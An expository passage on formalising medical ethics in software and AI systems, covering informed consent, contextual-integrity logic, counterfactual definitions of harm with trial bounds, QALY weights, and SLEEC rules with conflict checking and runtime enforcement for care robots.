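Nearly all the participants in these clinical trials would have had a complete consent record, but many did not understand important parts of what they had agreed to. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 103 studies. About three-quarters of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, but only about half understood that chance would decide which treatment they received, and 55% could name at least one risk.

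A system could require patients to pass a short test before it accepts their consent. This is an improvement because software can check whether a patient scored at least 8 out of 10. But somebody has to choose the questions and the pass mark. A patient who correctly answers that a drug damages the kidneys in 1% of people may still not grasp what dialysis would do to her life. A strict test would also exclude people who struggle with written questions. Under the English Act, a person can meet the requirement to understand if she can follow an explanation suited to her, for example in simple language or with pictures.

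Even disclosure depends partly on judgement. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. A small risk of hoarseness after neck surgery may matter little to most patients but a great deal to a singer. A log can prove that every patient received the same list of risks, but that list may omit the risk that matters to the singer.

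Conversational software could help here because patients can ask it questions for as long as they like. In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) consider a hypothetical "Consent-GPT" that would talk to patients in the weeks before surgery. They cite a randomised trial as evidence that language models can improve patients' understanding of the information needed for consent. They also worry that Consent-GPT would miss non-verbal signs that a patient is confused, under duress or lacks capacity.

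Consent to AI-assisted care also raises the question of how much patients need to know about the AI. Mittelstadt (2021), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, argues that patients often know too little about how these systems use their data to give free and informed consent. Hardly any patients understand the statistics behind these systems, but few know how an anaesthetic works either, and we do not usually think this invalidates their consent. Instead of statistical knowledge, it seems more reasonable to require that they understand what the system will influence, how often it is wrong, where their data will go and what happens if they refuse, though people can reasonably disagree about that list.

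### A free choice

A form can be complete and still not record a free choice. In *Re T* (1992), the English Court of Appeal considered the case of a young pregnant woman who had been in a car accident. After spending time alone with her mother, a committed Jehovah's Witness, she told staff that she did not want a blood transfusion, although she was not a Jehovah's Witness herself. She later signed a refusal form, but nobody had explained that she might need blood to stay alive. When she became critically ill, the court held that doctors could lawfully give her a transfusion, partly because her mother's influence meant that the refusal was not truly her own.

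Any reasonable formula for a valid refusal would include a predicate for voluntariness, but a careless system would have set it to true because the form was signed. The judges needed to know about the patient's conversation with her mother, their relationship, the patient's physical state and what staff had told her. They also had to distinguish pressure from persuasion, because relatives may lawfully argue with a patient, even strongly. Advice that one daughter would welcome from her mother could be impossible for another to resist.

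Patients can feel pressure to consent even when nobody intends it. A patient whose psychiatrist decides when she can go home may agree to phone monitoring because she fears that refusing will look uncooperative. If a clinic offers therapy only through an app that collects data, patients can refuse the data collection only by giving up the therapy. European data protection law treats consent as doubtful where there is a clear imbalance of power, which is one reason hospitals often rely on other legal grounds for using records.

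Allen and colleagues add that the consent software itself could sway patients by tailoring its answers to their emotions. They give the example of a drug company that wants more people to join its trials. Such a system could sway patients even if everything it told them was accurate and it kept a perfect transcript of every conversation.

Software can still collect useful warning signs. It can record who was in the room, how long the patient had to decide and whether the clinic offered the same care without monitoring. It can also count refusals. If 400 patients in a row have agreed to share their phone data, somebody should find out whether they felt able to say no. But the acceptance rate would also be high if the monitoring were helpful and patients trusted the clinic.

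### Purpose in machine-readable form

Purpose seems the easiest condition to formalise, because patients can choose from a list. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, has a format called the Consent resource that can state who gave consent and when, whether the default is to permit or deny, and which exceptions apply. Exceptions can depend on the recipient, kind of data, action, dates and purpose, which is a code for something like treatment, payment or research. Before a hospital releases a record, its software can compare the request with these fields.

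Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder permits her clinic to share data on her prescriptions and phone activity only for treatment. Over the next two years, three organisations want to use this data.

| Sender and recipient | What they send | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic to hospital psychiatrist | Her records | Her treatment |
| Hospital to software company | Her records without her name | Training a model that predicts relapse |
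| Software company to life insurer | Her risk score from the model | Setting the price of her policy |

The software should allow the first transfer and block the third. It refuses the second if the hospital codes it as research, but allows it if the hospital argues that the model will improve treatment and codes it as treatment. The check compares one code with another and cannot determine whether either describes what the company will do.

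A similar argument was central to a real dispute in Britain. The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind, a company owned by Google, the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. The trust considered this to be part of patients' direct care. In 2017, the UK's data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law, partly because patients would not reasonably have expected their records to be used this way.

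Patients' expectations are central to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed. On this view, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality. Consent is only one possible term. A doctor can properly pass test results to a specialist without asking the patient for a new signature, but sending them to the patient's employer would normally be improper.

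Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned this theory into temporal logic. Slightly simplified, their central rule is:

G ( send(p₁, p₂, m) ∧ contains(m, q, a) → at least one positive norm holds ∧ every negative norm holds )

Whenever anyone sends personal information, some norm must allow it and no norm may forbid it. This rule applies to every sender p₁, recipient p₂ and message m, and to every person q about whom the message contains information of kind *a*. A positive norm describes a flow that the setting allows, such as a clinic sending prescriptions to the patient's psychiatrist. A negative norm sets a condition, such as requiring a psychiatrist's approval before a patient receives her psychotherapy notes.

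The formula handles the bipolar patient's case better than the purpose code because it also takes account of who receives the data. No ordinary norm of medicine allows a hospital to send psychiatric records to a software company, so the second transfer fails unless somebody adds one. Whether to add it is a question about values. Under Nissenbaum's theory, established norms carry some weight, but a new practice can replace them if it serves the aims of the setting better. A model that prevents relapses might do so. The logic can check compliance with any set of norms it is given, so a hospital could pass by writing permissive ones.

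The rule also covers only the sending of information. If the hospital trains the model on its own computers, it sends nothing, so the rule does not apply. The insurer could also avoid the rule by buying the trained model and running it on what applicants disclose. No message would then contain anything about the woman in particular, yet she might pay more because of a pattern that her records helped to reveal.

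Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, tried to define purpose in terms of planning. They held that someone uses information for a purpose if the information influences how they plan to achieve it. An auditor can therefore model what a person would do if treatment were the only aim, and compare this with the log. Opening the woman's record before her appointment fits such a plan, but exporting the records of 40,000 discharged patients probably does not. A mismatch is good evidence of a breach, but a match is weaker evidence of compliance because the same action can serve two purposes. For example, a doctor who opens a neighbour's record for treatment may also be curious.

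### Care without the patient's present consent

Forbidding all care without valid consent would be dangerous. An unconscious man with internal bleeding cannot consent to surgery, and waiting could kill him. Adedeji and colleagues' consent formulas cover research data, where refusing to collect anything is usually safe.

The English Act also allows care without consent if the carer takes reasonable steps to establish whether the person has capacity, and reasonably believes both that the person lacks it and that the care is in their best interests. The carer is then in the same legal position as if the person had consented, but can still be liable for negligence. This rule does not override a valid advance refusal of treatment. It also generally does not override a decision by someone with legal authority to act for the person, although staff may give life-sustaining treatment while a court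 resolves a dispute.

The conditions concern the carer's beliefs, so treatment can be lawful even if the patient turns out to have had capacity. A formula that used only Cap(p, d, t) would get such a case wrong. Software can record the steps the carer took and what she wrote down at the time, but a person has to judge whether her beliefs were reasonable.

A patient's best interests are no easier to compute. The decision-maker must consider her past and present wishes, her beliefs and values, and what her carers and relatives think she would want. He must also consider whether and when she is likely to regain capacity. Surgeons who have stopped a patient's bleeding should therefore not go on to repair a harmless hernia if she will be able to decide about it next week.

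Some patients have already chosen a proxy under the Act, which lets an adult with capacity give another person a lasting power of attorney over health decisions. The document must be registered. It takes effect for health decisions only when the patient lacks capacity or the proxy reasonably believes that she does, and it covers life-sustaining treatment only if it expressly says so. Much of this suits a formal check, and software can store the registration and its scope. But software cannot establish whether a son who refuses an expensive care home for his mother is thinking of her interests or his inheritance.

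The Act's powers over people who lack capacity generally do not apply to children under 16. The House of Lords decided in the 1985 *Gillick* case that a child under 16 in England can consent to treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp what it involves. A 15-year-old may therefore be able to consent to a vaccination but not to a risky operation. A parent normally decides for younger children.

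A language model can misjudge even clear cases. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, asked three models about 44 invented cases on patient autonomy. In one, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs non-urgent surgery. Gemini 1.5 answered that the surgeon could proceed because the operation was in her best interests. It answered correctly when instead asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority".

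Better prompts raised the models' agreement with a panel of doctors from kappas of 0–0.32 to 0.73–0.82. But Mugu and colleagues had refined the prompts on the same 44 cases, so the higher figures may not carry over to new cases. The models are also old, and a newer one might well get the girl's case right without help. A hospital would still have to make sure that somebody raised the issue of consent.

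Fluctuating illness is the hardest case for a stored consent value. Suppose the woman with bipolar disorder has agreed in advance to phone monitoring during manic episodes, but in her next episode demands that it stop. If she still has capacity for this decision, the clinic must treat her demand as a withdrawal. If she has lost it, the Act requires those deciding for her to consider both her earlier agreement, especially if she put it in writing, and what she wants now. It does not specify which should prevail. A consent record can preserve her earlier statement with its date and prompt staff to reassess her. A clinic could also ask her in advance what it should do if she objects while ill. Her answer would not bind anyone, but it would give those deciding for her much better evidence of her wishes.

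### What consent records can prevent

None of this makes formal consent records pointless. Many breaches involve no subtle question about freedom or understanding, and software that controls access to the data can prevent several kinds:

- using data when there is no consent on record, or before the patient gave it;
- continuing after she has withdrawn or her consent has expired, which is what the withdrawal formula was for;
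- releasing data to a recipient, or for a declared purpose, that she excluded;
- accepting a decision from a proxy whose registered authority does not cover it.

Mistakes like these can affect many people at once. In 2018, the British government disclosed that a software fault had stopped the objections of about 150,000 patients in England from reaching NHS Digital, which then ran the national data service. The patients had told their family doctors not to let their confidential data be used beyond their own care, but for about two years NHS Digital released it for research and audit. Nobody had to judge whether the objections were free or informed, because the patients had made their wishes clear. A formal check on the whole path from the doctor's screen to the national database could have found the fault, but a check on NHS Digital's own system would have passed because the objections never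 reached it.

Consent records can also make human review easier. An assessor who knows that a patient signed four minutes after receiving a long document, with her husband present, has a reason to talk to her alone. But staff may take a complete record as proof that the conversation has already happened. A hospital can reduce that risk by labelling each field with what it records, such as "form signed" or "Dr Lee judged that she had capacity for this decision on 3 March", instead of "consent valid".

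## Harm and what it is measured against

"First, do no harm" is hard to turn into a formal constraint, even though it only forbids something. Surgeons cut people open and chemotherapy makes patients sick, but hardly anyone thinks that this breaks the rule. The rule concerns whether patients end up worse off, but it doesn't specify what to compare their condition with, when to compare it, or how to measure the difference.

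Suppose an operation kills 3 in 100 patients within a month, when nobody would have died that soon without it. After five years, 80 in 100 patients who had the operation are alive, compared with 60 in 100 who did not. Judged by survival, the operation is harmful at one month and beneficial at five years. If many of the survivors live in constant pain, somebody also has to decide how much pain outweighs an extra year of life.

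People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about harm if they measure it against different baselines. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a hypothetical AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall but sometimes misses a tumour that surgeons could have removed. A patient dies after the system misses such a tumour. The family compares this outcome with what would probably have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes that were possible under that policy.

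### Two formal definitions

The most widely accepted philosophical account of harm compares what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. It needs a default action ā, such as giving a placebo or following the usual guidelines, and a utility U, which is a number for how good an outcome is for the patient. Leaving out her medical history, which the full version includes, the harm to a patient who receives action a and has outcome y is

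harm = Σ P(y* under ā | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that she might have had under the default. Harm is therefore the average amount by which she would have been better off under the default, counting outcomes that are no better as zero. If recovery scores 1 and death 0, and a patient who died after treatment had a 30% chance of recovering without it, the harm is 0.3. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit.

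Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, d, which is a level of well-being. On their definition, an action harms a patient if both of these conditions hold:

- her outcome is worse than d;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The two definitions can give different results when a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the patient's original illness. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm, because the doctor took that action. Beckers and colleagues object that the doctor clearly did harm the patient, though by accident. Their definition counts this as harm if d is her well-being before she took the drug. Richens and colleagues could get the same result by making "no treatment"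 the default, but then the result depends on choosing the right default for each case.

The two accounts also treat causes differently. Suppose a nurse gives a man a fatal overdose, and an hour later a colleague connects a bag of the wrong blood. The blood would have killed him without the overdose, so under the simple comparison the overdose did no harm. Beckers and colleagues allow some facts to stay fixed while the action changes. If we hold fixed the fact that the blood did not kill him and remove the overdose, he lives, so the overdose harmed him. Richens and colleagues have an extended version that can handle such cases by following particular causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that it gives the modeller too much freedom in choosing the paths.

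A drawback of holding facts fixed is that amputating an infected leg to save a patient's life counts as a harm if d is the well-being of a healthy person with two legs. Beckers and colleagues therefore add "strict" harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have been worse.

Neither definition specifies the default. Beckers and colleagues note that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but arguably not in European countries where nobody expects one. In their view, people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain are also using different defaults. They regard this flexibility as a strength, and it does help people see exactly where they disagree. But a verifier needs one value of d, so somebody has to choose it.

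### What a trial cannot show

Even with an agreed default, the data may not reveal whether a treatment harms anyone. In an example from Richens and colleagues, 50% of patients recover from a disease without treatment and 80% recover with it. Two different treatments could produce these figures. One cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. The first harms nobody, but in their model the second harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered without it.

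The figures also fit a worse possibility, in which everyone whom the treatment kills would have recovered without it.

| Out of 100 patients | Harms nobody | Harms 10 | Harms 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover with or without treatment | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Recover only with treatment | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Recover only without treatment | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 | 0 |

In every column, 80 patients recover with treatment and 50 recover without it. To find the full range, let h be the number who recover only without treatment. Then 50 − h recover either way, and 80 − (50 − h), or 30 + h, recover only with treatment. The remaining 20 − h die either way. No group can contain fewer than zero people, so h must lie between 0 and 20.

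Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, give the general bounds. If T is the share of patients who recover with treatment and C the share who recover without it, a trial shows only that

max(0, C − T) ≤ P(harm) ≤ min(C, 1 − T)

A larger trial would measure the 80% and the 50% more precisely, but it would not narrow the range of 0 to 20%. Each patient is either treated or untreated, so nobody sees both outcomes for the same person. Dawid and Senn (2023) stress in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that this remains true after the trial. When a treated patient dies, we still do not know whether she would have lived without the treatment.

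Splitting the results by group can reveal harm that an average hides. Suppose the 20 patients harmed in the last column all carry a particular gene. A trial that recorded the gene would show that carriers always recover without the treatment and always die with it, and doctors would stop giving it to them. If nobody recorded the gene, the average result would still look good, and nobody would notice that the treatment caused these deaths. Researchers can keep looking for such groups, but failing to find one does not prove that the treatment harms nobody.

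### The assumption behind "harms no one"

To prove that the treatment harms no one, a verifier needs a premise about individuals. If Y is 1 for recovery and 0 for death, the premise is

for every patient i, Yᵢ(treated) ≥ Yᵢ(untreated)

Statisticians call the assumption that a treatment harms no one monotonicity. It makes h, the share of patients harmed, zero, so the proof takes one line, but the premise just restates the conclusion. Without it, the most that a verifier can prove from the trial is that the treatment harms at most 20% of patients. That guarantee is still useful and needs no assumption about individuals, though it does assume that future patients resemble those in the trial.

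Data can sometimes refute monotonicity. Mueller and Pearl recommend combining a trial with a survey of what happens when patients choose for themselves. Suppose 90% of patients recover when they choose, but only 80% would recover if everyone took the treatment. Patients who chose the treatment would have the same outcome in both situations, so the difference comes from those who avoided it. At least 10% of all patients must therefore have recovered without a treatment that would have killed them. This reasoning holds only if the trial and the survey cover the same kind of patients. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that real trials often select healthier people and that taking part can affect how patients respond.

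Confirming monotonicity is much harder. Even with both kinds of data, the upper bound on harm falls to zero for only a few treatments. For that to happen, either all the patients who would choose the treatment must recover with it or none of them can recover without it, and the same must be true of those who would avoid it.

### Whether hidden harm should guide treatment

Doctors normally recommend a treatment if it improves the average outcome for similar patients. Mueller and Pearl think this can overlook important harm to individuals. They describe a drug trial in which 10% of patients die in both the treated and untreated groups. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. They argue that if the drug also relieved pain temporarily, everyone would accept it in the first case, but people who did not urgently need the relief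 would be afraid to take it in the second.

This example is less convincing than it looks, because a patient who cannot tell which group she belongs to has a 10% risk of death in both cases, with or without the drug. Mueller and Pearl argue more convincingly that evidence of harm can prompt a search for markers of who will be harmed. In another of their invented examples, a drug raises men's survival from 21% to 49%, but combining the trial with a survey shows that 21% of men die because of the drug. The average alone would give researchers no reason to look for these men. If researchers could identify them in advance and withhold the drug from them, 70% of men would survive.

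Knowing about the harm is one matter and giving it extra weight is another. According to *Quantifying Harm* (2022), also by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, Mueller and Pearl take "first, do no harm" to mean that harm should count for more than benefit. The resulting rule is to treat if

P(benefit) > (1 + λ) × P(harm)

Here λ is what Richens and colleagues call harm aversion. If λ is 0, the rule is the same as choosing the option with the better average. If λ is 2, one harmed patient counts as much as three who benefit.

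Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, object that more people will generally die under such a rule. The last column of the recovery table shows how. The treatment benefits 50 patients and harms 20, and a doctor with λ = 2 would withhold it because 50 is less than three times 20. Withholding it spares the 20 patients it would have killed, but the 50 it would have saved die. Nobody could check afterwards whether the policy had worked as intended, because nobody would know which patients it had spared.

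A harm-averse rule expresses the view, held by many people, that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. But before treatment, each patient in the example faces a 20% risk of death if treated and a 50% risk if not, and most would surely want the treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud also note that in medical ethics, doctors who impose risks are usually judged by whether they gave the due standard of care. A doctor can meet that standard even if the treatment leaves some patients worse off.

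Mueller and Pearl replied that decision-makers need counterfactual reasoning, since averages had failed to reveal the harm to men. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, showed that averages reveal it too if one uses the survey. They divided the men by whether they would choose the drug:

| | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|
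| Men who would choose it | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would avoid it | 0% | 70% |

The averages within each group show both that the drug does harm and which men should avoid it. Sarvet and Stensrud proved that, given the same data, the two approaches always agree on whether the data establish any harm. This largely answers the argument from markers, though the two approaches can still recommend different treatments once harm has extra weight.

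Critics also complain that the bounds on harm are usually too wide to guide a decision. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reply that a doctor does not need the exact figure. The rule above is equivalent to treating when P(harm) is less than the average improvement divided by λ. In the recovery example with λ = 2, P(harm) would have to be below 15%, so a range of 0 to 20% does not settle whether to treat.

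A weaker assumption than monotonicity can sometimes settle whether a treatment meets the rule. Watson and Beckers assume that treatment never lowers any patient's chance of recovery, although luck may still decide who recovers. In their example, which uses the 49% and 21% survival rates with different survey data, this assumption lowers the maximum harm from 16% to 11.5%, which is below the 14% limit the rule sets when λ = 2. As with monotonicity, data can refute this assumption but can't confirm it.

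When recovery depends partly on chance, even a useless pill can count as harmful under a counterfactual definition. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of recovery with or without the pill. In Watson and Beckers's model, the pill "harms" the 25% of patients who would have recovered without it but happen not to recover with it. A constraint of zero harm would therefore forbid the pill. They suggest taking this background level of harm into account when choosing λ.

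### How the scale changes the answer

In the examples so far, every patient has either recovered or died. When outcomes come in degrees, counting the people harmed can give circular results. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show this in *Counterfactual Harm* with invented figures for tuberculosis (TB), where "latent" means that the infection is present but not active.

| Treatment | Better outcome | Worse outcome |
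|---|---|---|
| None | 5/6 have latent TB | 1/6 die |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 recover, with side effects | 1/2 have TB that resists even strong drugs |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 recover, without side effects | 5/6 have TB that resists weak drugs |

They rank latent TB above both resistant forms, and TB that resists only weak drugs above TB that resists strong ones. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. A doctor who made both switches would end up prescribing weak antibiotics, which leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment.

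The circle arises because the count ignores the size of each harm and because the baseline changes at each step. The formula of Richens and colleagues avoids the circle if the default stays fixed, because every treatment then gets a single score. But the scores depend on the utilities, which an agreed ranking of outcomes does not determine. Sawant and Stensrud give two scales from 0 to 10 that both respect the ranking. If latent TB scores 5 and the most resistant form scores 3, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment comes last. If these outcomes score 8 and 1 instead, the order of the three treatments is reversed.

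### Whose values the weights contain

Health economists often measure utility in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. They multiply each year of life by a weight for its quality, where 1 means full health and 0 means a state no better than being dead. Four years at a weight of 0.5 count as two QALYs. One way to find the weights is to ask people to imagine ten years in some state of health and say how many years of full health they would accept instead. Someone who answers "six" gives that state a weight of 0.6.

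The people who answer are often members of the public rather than patients. NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, prefers weights from the general population. This is reasonable for dividing a shared budget, because the public pays for it and the same scale applies to every disease. The public's weights work less well for deciding whether a treatment harms a particular person. People who live with a disability, for instance, often rate their lives more highly than others expect.

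Two dying patients have the same prognosis. Each could live for about 12 weeks under heavy sedation, or for about 6 weeks awake and in some pain. Both give the weeks awake a weight of 0.7. The first patient dreads pain and hopes to live until her grandchild is born, so she gives the sedated weeks a weight of 0.6. The second wants above all to talk with his family, so he gives the sedated weeks a weight of 0.2.

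| | Sedation, 12 weeks | Awake, 6 weeks | Effect of sedation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 7.2 | 4.2 | Benefit of 3.0 |
| Second patient | 2.4 | 4.2 | Harm of 1.8 |
| Average weights | 4.8 | 4.2 | Benefit of 0.6 |

A program using the average weights would conclude that sedation benefits both patients, which would be wrong for the second patient even though the arithmetic was correct. Richens and colleagues avoid this mistake by using the patient's own utility. Beckers and colleagues usually do the same, but they also allow someone else's, such as a parent's when the question is whether refusing a child ice cream harms the child.

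To use patients' own values, a hospital has to ask patients what they value, and their answers may change as the illness progresses. Some patients also care most about something that no health scale includes. For example, a person may refuse life-saving treatment for religious reasons.

### Harms that suit a hard limit

Some harms need none of this at the bedside. If a patient has a severe allergy to a drug, a program can enforce the rule

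F( Give(drug, p, t) ∧ RecordedAllergy(p, drug) )

which forbids giving patient p a drug to which her record lists an allergy. A maximum dose works in the same way, like the limit in the vancomycin proof. Nobody has to work out what would have happened to this patient otherwise, because doctors have already made the comparison for patients in general and concluded that almost none would gain from crossing the line.

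Such limits still depend on accurate records and suitable thresholds. Most people whose records list a penicillin allergy are not allergic when tested. A rule that blocks penicillin for everyone with a recorded allergy would protect those who are allergic but deny the others what may be the best antibiotic for their infection. A hospital can reduce that harm without weakening the rule by testing people whose allergy is doubtful.

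Below a maximum dose, choosing a dose is again a trade-off. Richens and colleagues used data from a randomised trial to model how patients respond to different doses of a drug. They found that the standard method of choosing a dose did unnecessary harm, and that a harm-averse method could choose a much less harmful dose that was no less effective. A program could prove that both doses were under the limit, but the claim that one does less harm depends on a model of how individual patients would have responded to a different dose.

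## Exceptions and conflicts between rules

Doctors sometimes have to give penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. A pregnant woman with syphilis may need it because no other drug reliably protects the baby, so staff give her tiny, increasing doses until she can tolerate it. The allergy rule in the previous section would forbid this treatment. A designer can write the exception into the rule, or rank the principles behind the rules and have a program determine which one takes priority.

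### Exceptions written with "unless"

SLEEC rules, such as the curtain rule, take the form "when ... then ... unless ...". The "unless" clause is a defeater, which cancels or replaces the rule's ordinary requirement in stated circumstances. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate defeaters with ALMI, a prototype home-care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One of its rules concerns meals:

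R1: when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater

Capitalised words are events, and words that start in lower case are measures, which the robot can check whenever it needs to. At a scheduled mealtime, the robot has ten minutes to tell the user, but if she is busy it reminds her later. In plainer words, the rules for emergencies are:

R2: when a smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.

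Rule R3 requires a call to emergency support within four minutes when the user is on the floor. If humanAssents is false, the rule instead forbids calling for four minutes.

The measure humanAssents is true only if the user agrees to the call.

### Two faults in the emergency rules

Suppose the user falls at 12:00 and tells the robot not to call anyone. R3 then forbids a call until 12:04. If a smoke alarm goes off at 12:01, R2 requires a call by 12:03, so the robot has to break one of the rules. Each rule is reasonable by itself, so a designer who read them one at a time could easily miss the conflict, but a model checker can find it. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which would let the robot call between 12:01 and 12:03 and obey both rules.

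R3 also fails when the user is unconscious. She cannot assent, so humanAssents is false and the rule forbids the call just when she needs it most. A solver can detect this fault by checking whether the rules ever allow the robot to call for an unresponsive person. The repair adds a measure, userResponsive, so the robot must now be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether the user responds. With both changes, the rule becomes:

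Rule R3′ requires the system to call emergency support within four minutes when the user is on the floor. If humanAssents is false and userResponsive is true, the system must instead not call for one minute.

The drawback of the shorter ban is that R3′ neither forbids nor requires a call after 12:01. A robot would comply with the rule if it called an ambulance at 12:02 against the user's wishes, or if it left her on the floor all afternoon without registering another fall. Keeping the four-minute ban and adding an exception for fires would have protected her refusal for longer. Calinescu and colleagues describe a similar exception in the robot's software, where a smoke alarm takes priority over a refusal, but their printed rules do not include it.

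### A refusal that the repaired rule accepts

Suppose a user with early dementia falls and hits her head. When the robot asks whether she is okay, she answers, "I'm fine, go away." She is responsive and has not assented, so R3′ does not require a call. But she may be bleeding inside her skull, and the injury or the dementia may prevent her from weighing that risk. A carer would ask her what happened and what day it is, and might call an ambulance anyway. R3′ treats her like a user who tripped over a rug and is only embarrassed, because the rule has no condition on decision-making capacity.

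Adding a hasCapacity measure to the defeater would separate these cases, but whatever supplied its value would make the same two kinds of error as the capacity classifier described earlier. Giving the robot a different response might help more. When a user who may be confused refuses an ambulance, the robot could ring a relative or a nurse who can talk to her.

The measure humanAssents has a similar weakness. It is false when the user refuses help, but also when she gives an unrelated reply to the robot's question, such as "Where's the cat?"

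### What the tools can find

Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, describe a tool that looks for five kinds of fault:

- vacuous conflict: whenever the rule's trigger occurs, the system has to break some rule;
- situational conflict: the system has to break a rule in certain situations, as with R2 and R3;
- redundancy: removing the rule would not allow any new behaviour;
- over-restrictiveness: the rules make something desirable impossible, such as calling help for an unconscious person;
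- insufficiency: the system can do something undesirable while obeying every rule.

The tool turns each of these into a question for a solver. To test whether a rule is redundant, for example, it combines the other rules with the statement that the system breaks the rule being tested. If these cannot all be true together, the other rules already guarantee the tested rule. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) proves this method correct for redundancies and vacuous conflicts. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends repairing vacuous conflicts before situational ones, because any situation that triggers a vacuously conflicting rule also creates a conflict.

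Such faults are common even when experts write the rules. In a study by Kolyakov and colleagues, eight people, including a doctor, a lawyer, an ethicist and two engineers, wrote 233 rules. The tool helped them find 40 faults, about one for every six rules, before anyone built a system to follow them. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives another example, in which a rule that protects the user's privacy and autonomy blocks a message to a caregiver that another rule requires.

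A solver can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. Over-restrictiveness and insufficiency depend on what people want, so people have to supply "facts", which are things the system must remain able to do, and "concerns", which are things it must not do. If nobody lists "a confused user with a head injury gets no help" as a concern, the tool will not report that R3′ allows it. The ALMI rules shown here have no measure for confusion or head injuries, so someone would have to add these before that concern could be written. R1 has a less serious gap, because it sets no deadline for the later reminder. A user who is busy all day could miss lunch without the robot breaking the rule.

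People also have to choose the repair. Kolyakov and colleagues gave four participants improved explanations of the faults, and all four resolved the faults faster than with the older version. But the experiment measured speed, so it does not show whether the repairs were good. Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling the project as a positive outcome if the people involved cannot agree on the requirements.

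Once people have settled the rules, software can check a robot's design against them. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, engineers mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The software prints a sequence in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the call for help comes after the four-minute limit.

### Nine rules on a running robot

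*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes enforcing SLEEC rules while a system is running. In its scenario, a robot guides patients with diabetes through exercise and meals at a rehabilitation centre. The scenario has nine rules, with 23 clauses counting the exceptions. A monitor turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is not exercising", and an enforcer determines what the rules require. The robot receives these requirements as tasks that override its other plans.

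The researchers ran 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the system produced the expected response in all of them. Enforcing the rules added 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. Evaluating them took only 1.68 milliseconds of this. In further tests with artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but many sets with about 300 clauses still took less than 300 milliseconds. Speed is therefore unlikely to be an obstacle for a care robot.

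These results show that the software follows its rules, but they are no evidence that the rules are right, because De Sanctis and colleagues derived the expected responses from those rules. The robot never had to recognise that a patient was in pain, because the test program supplied such conditions directly to keep perception errors from affecting the results. In a separate demonstration, a humanoid robot carried out one of the rules, though that prototype does not yet handle time limits.

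The rule in the demonstration applies when a patient is not exercising during a training session:

- by default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise;
- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case it encourages the patient;
- unless it has already done so, in which case it asks on its screen what the patient wants;
- unless the patient has physical problems from the exercises, in which case it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

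The exceptions are nested, so each one counts only if all the earlier ones apply. Suppose a patient completes every repetition and then feels chest pain. The exceptions apply only if he did fewer repetitions than expected, so the robot shows him the next exercise. In a test case with these conditions, that would be the correct response. De Sanctis and colleagues nested the exceptions so that the robot would not call a nurse whenever a patient lost motivation. They acknowledge that the robot's other software should deal with severe physical problems.

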